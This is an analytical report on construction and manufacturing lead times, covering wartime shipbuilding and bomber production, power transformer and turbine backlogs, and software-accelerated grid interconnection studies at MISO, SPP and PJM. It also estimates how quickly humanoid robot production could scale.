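New processes could save more time. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee 3D-printed a large steam-turbine blade in 12 hours, and one can be finished in two weeks, including machining, according to ORNL's *Metal steam turbine blade shows cutting-edge potential*. The usual wait for large castings and forgings was seven or eight months, though that includes time spent in a queue. Steam turbines also run much cooler than the hot section of a gas turbine, so the result doesn't show that printing can replace the single-crystal blades used there.

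Better checking before a required test saves time mainly by preventing failures during the test. Suppose a contract requires a new plant to run for 30 days without interruption before the owner accepts it. If a pump fails on day 20 and takes 5 days to repair, the run must start again and acceptance comes on day 55. Software that detects the faulty pump in advance saves 25 days, but the run still takes 30 days.

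Virtual commissioning of fabs has the same aim. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* describes a German example that saved energy and money, but gives no figure for time. Engineers can test parts of a plant in parallel, but they can test the whole plant only when it is complete. Standard designs would also save time, because a manufacturer could do some tests once per design instead of once per unit.

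Owners could also accept fewer tests. That carries a risk, since EPRI's experts say that quality problems in turbine parts are often found only after the parts enter service.

**Skilled labour.** Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024 to learn its process alongside IBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Turbine makers lack people who can do precision casting and coating. When Siemens expanded its turbine plant in Charlotte, it received about 2,000 applications for every 50 factory jobs, and about 200 of those applicants passed the first screening.

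AI instruction and inspection could shorten training, and extra crews can work in parallel where there is room. But some of the knowledge is hard to put into software. MD&A spent a decade learning to copy GE rotors, and its engineers found they couldn't tell from laser scans how a part's surface had been coated or treated. Planning can also reduce labour. Siemens rearranged the work in Charlotte and cut production time by 30 percent compared with an older plant. Human engineers did that around 2011, so AI may find less to improve in factories that have already been redesigned this way.

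The Charlotte plant uses custom-made boring machines that cost about $4 million each, and Cutting Tool Engineering describes lathes that can turn a 200-ton rotor. A company that lacks such a machine has to wait for it, however good its plans are, but it waits only once per machine rather than for every turbine. AI forecasts could therefore help if they led companies to order machines earlier, and several machine builders could work on different orders in parallel.

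A new design can sometimes avoid the need for the scarce machine. In the Energy Department's examples, a three-phase 765 kV transformer weighs 410 tons, while a single-phase unit of the same voltage class weighs 235 tons. Single-phase units are easier to move, but the factory has to make three of them to replace one three-phase transformer.

### Quoted lead times and estimated process times

The last column of the table is approximate and assumes present technology, normal working hours, and no queue at the manufacturer or its suppliers. The transformer and turbine estimates are based mostly on deliveries from years when demand was weaker, so the true minimum could be lower. The quoted times for the turbine's site work and the fab consist mostly of work rather than waiting, so removing queues would save less time there.

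| Item and period measured | Quoted lead time | Estimated process time |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer, order to delivery | 29–33 months (US averages, 2025) | 5–8 months |
| Heavy gas turbine, order to delivery | Almost 5 years on average (2025) | 1–2 years |
| Heavy gas turbine, delivery to operation | Up to 18 months | Up to 18 months |
| Advanced chip, blank wafer to finished wafer | 14–20 weeks | 2–10 weeks |
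| Advanced chip, finished wafer to packaged and tested chip | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 6 weeks; 3 or less for simple chips |
| New fab with a proven process, finished building to volume production | 9–11 months (TSMC's second Arizona fab) | 6–11 months |

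## Wartime programmes and record-speed builds

A large power transformer takes about five to eight months to make and deliver when factories work normal hours and have no backlog of orders. Governments at war work longer hours, as do companies that expect to earn a great deal from opening early. Their fastest projects indicate how much time urgency and money can save without help from AI. In the Second World War, American shipyards cut the time to build a cargo ship from more than six months to about one, though this took roughly two years of practice.

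### Liberty ships

In 1941 the US Maritime Commission began an emergency programme to replace and enlarge the merchant fleet. Its main product was the Liberty ship, a welded cargo ship with a displacement of 7,000 tons. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them over four years. The first ships in each yard took more than six months from keel laying to delivery, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999). By late 1943 the yards needed only 30 days.

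In most yards, steel entered on the inland side, and workers welded it into large sections in a prefabrication area. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the ways, the berths where crews assembled the hull. After the launch, the ship moved to a dock for painting, wiring and rigging, and the yard typically laid another keel on the empty way within a day.

Slipways were usually the bottleneck, so yards tried to minimize each hull's time on them. *Liberty Ships Part 3*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, reports that the average time on the slipways fell by 80 percent between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth. Oregon Shipbuilding kept up a pace of 17 days per round in mid-1943. At that pace, a yard with ten slipways would launch a ship every 1.7 days, compared with every 8.5 days if each hull stayed five times as long.

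Prefabrication also makes the building times look shorter than they were. Building times are counted from the laying of the keel, but workers may already have welded many of the sections by then. In the extreme case, a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, having already prefabricated much of the ship. Naval Gazing calls such records propaganda exercises.

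Labour productivity improved less than building time. It rose by about 40 percent a year, so after two years each ship needed roughly half as much labour. To do half the work in a sixth of the time, a yard must put about three times as much labour into each ship per day, or do more of the work before the measured building time begins. Much of the time saving therefore came from more people working in parallel.

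Economists long attributed the productivity gains to learning by doing. In the usual model, the labour needed for a ship is

H = a·x⁻ᵇ

where x is the number of ships the yard has built so far, a is the labour needed for the first one, and b measures how fast the yard learns. If labour per ship halves between the 10th ship and the 100th, b is about 0.3, and each doubling of x cuts labour by about 19 percent. But the yard may also have bought cranes and welding equipment in the meantime. If those purchases alone would have cut labour by 30 percent, b is only about 0.15, and each doubling of x cuts labour by 10 percent.

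Thompson (2001), the published version of the study, used archival records to test this. Including data on the yards' new capital changed the estimated rate of learning, so earlier studies had probably attributed some of the equipment's effect to experience. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain by building worse ships. A 30-day build time leaves out any repairs a ship needed soon after delivery.

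### Willow Run

The Ford Motor Company tried to build bombers the way it built cars. In December 1940 the US government asked it to make 1,200 B-24 bombers, and construction of a plant at Willow Run, Michigan, began in April 1941 (Weber 2001, *A Historical Perspective*). Ford built its first bomber there by May 1942, but the plant then struggled for more than a year.

One cause was the existing drawings of the B-24, which Ford found incomplete and inconsistent. Its engineers redrew the whole aircraft. Another was that the government kept changing the design. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford, the museum that holds many of the company's records, explains that Ford's methods depended on a fixed design and that each change required slow and expensive work on the assembly line. Critics called the plant "Will it Run".

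In April 1944, three years after construction began, the plant completed 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or about one every 62 minutes. Ford took about 31 months from the start of construction to finish its first thousand bombers, but only about ten more months to reach its six-thousandth.

Ford was planning to build 650 bombers a month at Willow Run when the government drastically cut its order, because it now wanted the more advanced B-29 for the war against Japan. The plant could build bombers at a high rate, but it took so long to reach full speed that demand for them fell just as it was getting there.

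An AI system could probably have helped with the drawings and perhaps with rearranging the line after each design change. But it couldn't have determined in 1941 which changes the air forces would want after flying the B-24 in combat. Aircraft makers dealt with late changes partly by sending finished aircraft to separate modification centres, where crews took them apart and altered them. This kept the assembly lines moving, but bombers leaving the factory weren't always ready for use.

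Pressure seems to have improved how factories worked. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) studied American aircraft production during the war, using shifts in demand between types of aircraft to separate the effect of orders from other causes. Larger orders raised productivity, mainly in plants already short of capacity, which improved their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. If better methods were available all along, a good planner might find them without an emergency. Absenteeism would be harder for a planner to fix because it depends on what workers are willing to do.

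### Six demand shocks

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for evidence in six cases where war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. The table gives yearly output multipliers for each case, where 1.25 means output was 1.25 times the previous year's. The last column converts the later multiplier into a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
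|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

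Denain and Rivière divide the later multiplier by the earlier one and conclude that demand shocks accelerated growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. That ratio makes the change look smaller than it was. For fighter planes it is 2.2, but the doubling time fell from about 37 months to 8.

Synthetic rubber had the fastest growth in the table, yet the industry still took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency. It took that long because it started from almost nothing. An industry that makes 1 percent of what the country needs and grows 4.65-fold each year takes three years to meet the whole need, plus any time spent building the first plants.

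The drone figures are harder to interpret. Denain and Rivière also write that FPV production grew from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. A multiplier of 1.32 would little more than double output in three years, so the row may describe drone production in general. If so, it understates the workshops' growth. The workshops didn't have to wait for new factories, which is one reason small-drone production is a poor guide to how fast turbine production could grow.

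The American figures from the Second World War also depended on existing factories. Car makers stopped making cars and converted their plants to military production. Governments could order such a change, but a company that needs transformers today can't make a car manufacturer produce them. When the wartime demand disappeared, production fell sharply, and turbine makers now fear the same thing.

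### Tesla Shanghai and the first Colossus

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, according to Denain and Rivière. That excludes the time Tesla took to choose the site, design the plant and ramp up to volume production. Tesla was already making the same model in California, so it could build the factory around a car and a process it knew, advantages that Ford lacked with the B-24.

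Eight months is less exceptional in China than it would be elsewhere. New factories there usually take 10 to 12 months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 is realistic when cost is not a constraint. Comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Tesla therefore beat the usual Chinese timeline by 2 to 4 months, while building in China rather than the West saved at least a year. The conditions that make Chinese factories quick to build seem to matter more than any one company's urgency.

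The best-known recent record is xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company says construction took 122 days. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that the company had been told to expect two years. That would make the build six times faster than expected, but this compares a reported time with an estimate that may have assumed a different kind of project.

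The company put the computers in an existing factory building, so its crews didn't have to clear land, pour large foundations or put up walls and a roof. Gas turbines at the site supplied power, which let the company start before it had a full grid connection.

Epoch AI says the company may have installed the turbines before it received permits. In the United States, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permit requirements, which let regulators examine the effect on the air before the turbines run. The NAACP makes a similar complaint about the turbines at Colossus 2 in its lawsuit.

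Colossus 2 also suggests that the company can't repeat the 122-day time at will. It took nearly 8 months from land clearing to the first running chips, although it too used an existing building. The second project was much larger and was timed from an earlier stage of work, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

### What it costs to save a month

Most projects could finish sooner if their owners paid more, but owners usually choose not to because each additional month saved costs more than the last. The table describes a hypothetical factory where workers construct the building while suppliers make the equipment. Once both are ready, engineers connect and test everything.

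| Step | Normal time | Shortest time | Cost of each month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 12 months | 8 months | $2 million |
| Equipment | 10 months | 7 months | $5 million |
| Connection and testing | 3 months | 2 months | $8 million |

At the normal pace, the factory opens in month 15. The first two months are cheap to save because only the building is on the critical path. Spending $4 million finishes it in 10 months, so the factory opens in month 13. After that, the building and the equipment take equally long, so the owner has to speed up both, at $7 million a month. Saving two more months this way costs $14 million, and cutting one month from testing costs another $8 million. The factory then opens in month 10, after $26 million of extra spending, and more money can't bring the date forward unless someone finds a different way to build.

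An owner who gains $6 million from each month of earlier operation would stop shortening the schedule at 13 months, while one who gains $20 million would shorten it to 10. A war greatly raises the value of finishing a month earlier, and a boom can too. Epoch AI puts the cost of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene at $32 billion. If the owners need a return of 10 percent a year, leaving the equipment idle costs them about $270 million a month, so they have good reason to pay more for speed than an ordinary factory owner would.

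Paying overtime is the simplest way to speed up a job. If workers go from 40 hours a week to 60 and are paid time and a half for the extra hours, the average hour costs 17 percent more. The job then takes two thirds of the time, provided that tired workers don't slow down or make more mistakes. Extra shifts avoid some of the fatigue but need more people. Even in its celebrated month, Willow Run ran two nine-hour shifts six days a week, leaving the plant idle for about a third of the time.

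Hiring more workers helps only up to a point, because they get in each other's way and have to coordinate. In a simple model, each worker on a site loses 0.5 percent of their time for every other person there. Fifty workers then do the work of about 38 people working without interference, and a hundred do the work of about 50. With 150 workers, output falls back to about 38. The Liberty yards got around this limit by moving welding off the slipways to roomier areas, so more people could work on the same ship without crowding the hull.

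Builders can sometimes overlap steps that normally follow one another. They may pour foundations before engineers have finished the design, which saves months if the design doesn't change. If it does change, crews have to break up concrete. Ford took this kind of risk at Willow Run by setting up an assembly line for an aircraft whose design was still changing.

Ordering equipment early is a similar gamble, and often a good one. Suppose a transformer costs $5 million and there is a 20 percent chance that the grid study will call for a different one. The expected loss from ordering early is then at most $1 million, and probably less because the owner could resell the transformer. If the early order brings the opening forward by 18 months, that is far cheaper than the $7 million a month in the example above.

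Spare capacity has to exist before the emergency. An idle factory or a stock of transformers costs money every year, and in most years nobody needs it. The alternative is to take capacity from another use. A US car plant can change over to a different product in 6 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière, much less time than a new plant takes, but whatever the plant would otherwise have made is lost.

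### The projects nobody remembers

Record times are a misleading guide to how long a hurried project will take. If a hundred companies each build a factory, the times might average 24 months with a standard deviation of 4 months. If those times follow a bell curve and differ only by luck, the fastest factory will take about 14 months. Its managers will probably explain how they did it, but a company that copies their methods should still expect to take 24 months.

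Hurrying can also lengthen the average build time. Suppose 30 percent of rushed projects open in 12 months, and the rest have to redo some of their work and open in 30. The average is almost 25 months, which is longer than a careful project that reliably takes 22. Journalists and historians write about the 12-month projects, and few people study the others. A record still shows that the minimum time is no longer than the record itself, but it is weak evidence of how often other projects could match it.

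Willow Run could easily have been counted as a failure. If the war in Europe had ended in the summer of 1943, people would remember the plant mainly for its delays.

Andrew Higgins, a New Orleans boatbuilder, got less far than Ford because the Maritime Commission cancelled his wartime project to build Liberty ships. Naval Gazing (2021) recounts how he enlisted senators and labour leaders to try to reverse the decision, and blamed shipbuilders in the Northeast who feared his competition after the war. Several congressional committees investigated, but the Commission prevailed by producing evidence that there wasn't enough steel. A new yard would have had to compete with existing ones for the same steel, so even a yard built in record time might have added few ships to the total.

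## Trials of AI in grid studies, permits and construction planning

Planning software saves time in the studies and paperwork that come before construction, whereas wartime shipyards saved time mainly through extra workers, better equipment and practice. In a test at MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, a program called SUGAR took 10 days to repeat a study of proposed power plants that had originally taken nearly two years.

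David Rosner, a commissioner at FERC, the federal energy regulator, cited the result in a letter urging grid operators to automate their studies. Rosner (2025) wrote that the software had "arrived at largely similar results". He named the grid operator and the program in a separate opinion in FERC's *Docket No. ER25-1594-000*.

SUGAR is simulation software, and MISO's account of it describes no use of AI. It calculates power flows with methods inspired by computer chip design and chooses grid upgrades by rules that MISO wrote down. Rosner treats AI as a possible later improvement to such tools.

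### What SUGAR reproduced

MISO studies each group of proposed plants, or cluster, in three phases. The test covered only the first phase for the 2021 cluster. In answers to webinar questions (ESIG, 2025), MISO says this phase originally took 600 days from its official start to its final results, excluding the second phase and all restudies.

In the first phase, SUGAR does most of what engineers used to do by hand. It assembles a model of the grid from several databases, adds the proposed plants and checks for common data errors. A quick approximate calculation finds likely overloads, and a fuller calculation that includes voltages confirms them. SUGAR then selects upgrades, splits their cost and recalculates. According to Campbell and colleagues, compiling the data and choosing upgrades had taken MISO's engineers the most time.

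SUGAR doesn't test whether generators stay in step with the grid after a fault. MISO's engineers still do that with other software in the later phases. MISO (2025), the report on the first phase for the 2022 cluster, also leaves the study of short circuits and effects on neighbouring grids until later. It warns that the lines' owners may not have fully reviewed the upgrades SUGAR chose.

The 600 days and the 10 days may also measure different things. The original study took 600 calendar days, including any time engineers spent waiting for data or correcting it. By the time of the test, MISO presumably had most of that data in usable form.

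MISO's later use of SUGAR in a real study is better evidence. The first phase for the 2023 cluster took about 90 days, compared with more than two years for earlier clusters. That is roughly 8 times faster, whereas the test suggested 60 times. Some of the gain may have come from the cluster's smaller size, since it had 351 requests and the 2022 cluster had 778.

The 90 days also exclude a long wait before the study began. RTO Insider's *2023 Queue Cycle Delayed into 2025 as MISO Seeks Software Help* (2024) reports that in August 2024 MISO delayed the 2023 cluster to see whether the software could help. *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025) reports that the study began about a year later. For the 2022 cluster, more than 27 months passed between the official start in March 2023 and the first-phase report. SUGAR still helped with that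 cluster by resolving problems that had been holding up the study indefinitely.

MISO checked SUGAR's accuracy itself and found that it matched 99.2 percent of the results of MISO's earlier analysis. This shows that SUGAR can stand in for the old software, though both programs could make the same mistakes. A small mismatch can also matter a great deal to one developer. If a study found 2,000 overloads, 16 of them would not match, and any one of those could require an expensive new line.

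Developers use the first-phase cost estimates to decide whether to continue, and those who withdraw later face larger penalties. In the 2022 cluster, the first phase assigned $17 million of upgrades to one 300 MW battery and $263 million to a 300 MW wind farm. Some developers told Campbell and colleagues that SUGAR's estimates give less certainty about costs than studies made with other tools. If the later phases have to correct many of the estimates, MISO could lose some of the time it saved.

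### Why MISO's delays continued

A June 2026 review by Campbell and colleagues found that delays and restudies were still a problem at MISO. MISO's published schedules show that it pushed back the 2022, 2023 and 2025 clusters by a few months in January, and that further delays followed every month until the review came out.

One reason is that the first phase is only part of the process. MISO's target schedule allows about 100 days for the first phase, 105 for the second, 60 for the third and 108 for negotiating the agreement. If the first phase took no time, the total would fall from 373 days to 273, making the process about 1.4 times faster. In 2025 MISO had no plans to use SUGAR in the second and third phases, although Campbell and colleagues say MISO has since used automation more broadly.

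Restudies are a bigger obstacle. In DOE's *i2X Studies, Tools, and Interconnection Consistency and Harmonization* (2026), the energy company Engie describes a "dreaded restudy loop". Five clusters were active in June 2026, and a withdrawal from an older one could change the costs for every later cluster. Two projects from the 2020 cluster were still in restudy. Engie said that a realistic opening date for projects from that cluster is now 2030 or later.

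Faster calculation should help with restudies too. Rosner's letter mentions software platforms said to cut restudies from weeks or months to days, though these appear to be the vendors' own claims. If a cluster needs four restudies, each with 60 days of calculation followed by 30 days for developers to decide whether to stay, the whole sequence takes 360 days. Cutting each calculation to 2 days would shorten the sequence to 128 days, 120 of them for developers' decisions.

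A grid operator could shorten the decision period, but developers need some of that time to talk to lenders and customers. Reducing the number of restudies, as Order 2023 is meant to do, would save more time.

### Faster progress at SPP

SPP, MISO's western neighbour, announced in September 2025 that it had cleared its backlog. It reported having studied 1,652 projects since 2022, with a combined capacity of 340 GW. SPP credits new software for much of this progress and gives two measurements:

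- Automation cut the time needed to build the basic grid models from 12 weeks to 2.
- An online system cut the average time for taking in an application from 10 hours to 5.

The first saving cuts ten weeks from a study process that lasts more than a year. The second comes to about 1,700 hours for the 345 projects in SPP's latest cluster, or nearly a year's work for one person. Both figures come from SPP's own presentation at an industry workshop, and Campbell and colleagues repeat them without reporting an outside check.

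Neither gain is clear evidence that AI helps. SPP built the models with a version of SUGAR, and the online system is mainly a place to share documents, data and deadlines. SPP also has a project with Hitachi and NVIDIA to apply AI to its grid studies, but the savings above came from other tools, so they aren't evidence of how well that project works.

Since both grid operators use SUGAR, the software alone can't explain why SPP has moved faster. SPP automated model building for its 2021, 2022 and 2023 clusters, so it saved time at several points in its backlog. It also stopped reviewing new applications for a while and skipped its 2025 cluster. But MISO skipped a cluster too, and RTO Insider's *MISO to Skip 2024 Queue Cycle While it Automates Study Process* (2024) reports that it took no new projects that year while it worked on the software.

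Cluster size is only a partial explanation. MISO's 2022 cluster had more than twice as many projects as SPP's largest, but SPP's was larger relative to demand, with 90 GW of proposed plants in a region where demand peaks at about 56 GW.

The two regions also handle urgent projects differently. SPP ran a fast lane once, while MISO admits new projects to its own every quarter and plans to continue until mid-2027. Developers in MISO's ordinary queue worry that fast-lane projects will use up spare grid capacity and cause more restudies. MISO replies that fast-lane projects won't directly affect the ordinary queue's study models or costs.

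SPP's lead may also be smaller than its announcement suggests. "Cleared" meant SPP was finishing the second study phase for the 2023 cluster, and in 2026 it was still restudying projects from 2022 and 2023. The 2024 cluster will be a better test. It started in December 2025 and should produce agreements in May 2027. That would take about 17 months, compared with three to four years at MISO.

### AI checks on applications at PJM

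PJM, the grid operator farther east, has a clearer plan to use AI. It is working with Google and Tapestry, which develops software for power grids, to check the data in connection applications. The AI is meant to flag possible gaps and errors so that PJM's engineers know where to look.

When PJM reopened its queue, it received 811 requests totalling 220 GW by the April 2026 deadline. It has 91 days to review them, an average of about nine a day. Campbell and colleagues report that PJM expected to use the AI tools for this work, but they don't report a measured saving.

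PJM has largely kept to the timetable for clearing its old queue, but that isn't evidence for Tapestry's AI, because PJM hired more staff and built its own conventional software. One program calculates each project's share of the upgrade costs, and another drafts agreements from templates. The effect of these tools would be hard to separate from that of the extra staff.

PJM could test the AI fairly by choosing half the applications at random for review with AI and having engineers review the rest in the usual way. It could then compare the two groups on hours spent and errors found later. The errors matter more, because wrong data about one plant can force engineers to repeat a study for the whole cluster.

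Vendors claim larger gains. According to pv magazine, a co-founder of Nira Energy told a conference that the company's software makes eight transmission planners look like 80. He also said that many planners spend 80 to 90 percent of their time handling data files and similar chores. Eliminating all of that work would let each planner do 5 to 10 times as much, so a tenfold gain requires both the 90 percent figure and complete automation of the chores. The claim also concerns planners' output, and a developer's wait could shrink much less.

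### Which delays planning tools can reach

The results at MISO and SPP show that software can greatly shorten calculation and some paperwork. Permits also involve paperwork, but much of the wait can have other causes. Suppose a permit takes 24 months: 12 for wildlife surveys that must cover every season, 3 for writing the application, and 9 for public comment and the agency's decision. Even if AI wrote the application instantly, the permit would still take 21 months. AI might also help the agency sort the comments, but the public needs time to write them, and officials are accountable for the decision.

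Local rules can force changes to a project that require a new grid study. Hickory Wind, a wind project in PJM's region, asked for a connection in 2016 and signed its agreement in 2022. A local zoning rule passed in 2023 then prevented it from using the planned connection point. The company offered to move the point by less than two miles, but PJM said this would require a new study and put the project at the back of the queue. FERC refused an exception.

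Rosner agreed with the decision but argued that automated studies might have given Hickory its agreement years earlier, perhaps early enough for the plant to be running by then. They might also have let PJM assess the new location without delaying anyone else. That seems right, though PJM would have had to change its rules as well as its software, because a two-day study is of little use if the developer still has to wait years for it to start.

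Better planning could also help with two problems during construction:

- **Sequencing.** Suppose a crane is due on site in March, but the foundation it needs won't be ready until May. A scheduling tool that spots the conflict in January can send the crane elsewhere first or bring the foundation work forward. This saves time only if the foundation is on the critical path.
- **Design errors.** If a cable route runs through a steel beam, an engineer may be able to correct the drawing in an hour. If the crew finds the problem on site, they may have to wait weeks for a new design and new parts. Software that checks the drawings can prevent that delay, but it can't make the correct parts arrive sooner than the factory can supply them.

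Like a factory that engineers have already reorganised, a company that coordinates its crews well and checks its drawings has less to gain from AI tools.

### Taking two years off a 5.5-year wait

US plants that opened in 2025 had waited a median of 5.5 years. If software removed a two-year study from that wait and nothing else changed, the wait would fall to about 3.5 years, a speedup of about 1.6 times.

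This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different groups of projects. The 5.5 years is a national median for finished plants, and the typical plant in that group applied around 2020. The two-year study was for MISO's 2021 cluster, which was still being processed in June 2026. Many plants never went through a study that long, so software couldn't have saved them two years.

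The subtraction also assumes that the study was on the critical path. If a gas turbine ordered on the day of the application can't be running until 4.5 years later, removing the study saves only one year.

On the other hand, a shorter study could also prevent later delays. Over two years, interest rates change, customers sign with other suppliers and towns pass new zoning rules. If faster results mean that fewer developers withdraw for these reasons, the remaining projects will face fewer restudies. The time saved could be large in a region like MISO, but the 90-day first phase is too recent to show whether this has happened.

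### Could cheaper applications lengthen queues?

The same tools that help grid operators study applications could help developers write more of them. Applying makes sense for a developer when the chance of success multiplied by the profit from success is greater than the cost of applying. If the profit would be $20 million and applying costs $2 million, the chance has to be above 10 percent. If the cost falls to $500,000, the chance only has to be above 2.5 percent, so many weaker projects are worth submitting.

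Developers respond to incentives of this kind. S&P Global reports that a MISO official linked the 171 GW of requests in 2022 to new federal tax credits and expected more than 70 percent of the projects to drop out. He thought the next round would bring roughly 200 GW of requests if the rules stayed the same.

But paperwork is now a small part of the cost. Engie estimates that a developer must commit nearly $2 million for a 200 MW project before MISO's first study phase, and would lose over 85 percent of it by withdrawing during negotiations over the agreement. If preparing the application costs another $200,000 and AI cuts this to $20,000, the total falls by about 8 percent, from $2.2 million to about $2 million, counting the whole commitment as a cost. Cheaper paperwork probably won't bring many more weak applications where deposits are this high, though it might where they are low.

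MISO has also limited how much capacity it will study in one cluster. The 2025 cluster reached the overall limit of about 78 GW, and another 31 GW of requests had to wait for the next one. The limit keeps a study from growing too large, but extra applications can still lengthen the wait to enter one.

AI could also reduce the number of applications. Developers already use screening software and run their own versions of MISO's studies before they apply. A developer who learns that a wind farm would need $263 million of grid upgrades may never apply. These private studies will be less reliable if many developers choose the same site at once, because each will have assumed that the spare capacity there was still available.

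A cap on places in the queue can also reward speed for its own sake. Clearway, an energy developer, objects in its opinion piece *The Fix for Overloaded Interconnection Queues* that a cap could favour applications that arrive only seconds before others. If every developer had an AI agent ready to file the moment applications opened, they would all spend money on the race and the grid operator would still study the same number of projects. California's grid operator instead scores projects on factors such as commercial readiness and the grid capacity available at their location, which gives developers more reason to spend money on preparing a project than on filing quickly.

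## How fast robots can be produced and put to work

Robots could do some of the work that planning software can't speed up, such as assembling equipment and loading machines. But manufacturers have to make the robots first, and buyers then have to get them working reliably. In 2025 the world produced only about 16,000 humanoid robots. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, factories could probably be making a few million a year about three years later.

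### Production in 2025 and 2026

Both estimates come from Denain and Rivière's April 2026 study for Epoch AI. The doubling times in the table are for yearly production and follow the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
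| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Their orders are therefore weak evidence of how many a factory owner would buy. If the trend did continue, production would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. The trend for four-legged robots is a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

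Even the starting figure for humanoids is uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure as Denain and Rivière, but the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments (TechNode, 2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* reports that Chinese companies shipped 14,400, about 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide.

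The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main statistical body, counts only about 7,000 humanoid robots sold worldwide. The count covers robots taller than 140 cm for professional use, according to Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. Even of these, many went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI, the IFR's secretary general says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

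Growth stayed close to the trend in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Doubling every six months would bring the year's total to 64,000. The total had passed 38,000 by the end of September. Counterpoint's August forecast of just over 50,000 for the year implies a doubling time of about seven months.

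Few of these robots work in factories. In the first half, 13 percent of shipments went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another firm, Smart Analytics Global, as saying that more than 70 percent went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but "commercial" probably includes robots that greet visitors or perform. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

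Figures for industrial robots, most of them arms, are much firmer. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024. At that rate, yearly installations would double in a little under seven years. The IFR expects slower growth, with 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The number of robots in use rose by about 400,000 in 2025, or 9 percent, which is less than the number installed because factories also retired old machines.

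China's official statistics show faster growth. The Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* cites output of 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, up 28.5 percent. That is almost as many as the IFR expects the whole world to install in the full year, so the Chinese figure probably covers more kinds of machine than the IFR's.

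### Estimating from past emergencies

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027. Demand for robots would be nearly unlimited, and manufacturers would have all the money they needed. They assume that humanoid production will have reached 200,000 a year by then, and that its growth will have slowed to a doubling about every 9 months.

They first apply the growth multipliers of 1.4 to 2.2 from earlier, mainly wartime, demand shocks. A doubling time of 9 months means that production grows 2.5-fold each year, so a similar shock would raise this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, yearly production would be between

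200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million

and

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million.

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. The same method gives 15 to 60 million four-legged robots.

Demand for machines that can replace manual workers could be much larger than demand for fighter planes or shells, which would justify spending more to remove every bottleneck. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change products. The comparison also doesn't identify which factory or part would hold up production, so Denain and Rivière made a separate estimate by counting factories and parts.

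### Counting factories

A rushed robot factory should take 6 to 9 months from groundbreaking to trial production in China, as Tesla's Shanghai car plant did, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, took 8 to 10 months to switch from combustion-engine cars to electric ones. Conversion saves little time in China, where a new building can be ready just as soon.

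Tesla is building a new factory in Texas for its Optimus humanoid, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year. Zhou (2026) reports in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* that construction began in late March 2026 and that most of the main steel frame was up by September. A rushed Chinese project might have reached trial production in about the same time.

Denain and Rivière estimate how many factories the world would need by starting with RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but its target is 10,000. They assume that it will reach 60 percent of that target, or roughly 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000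 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

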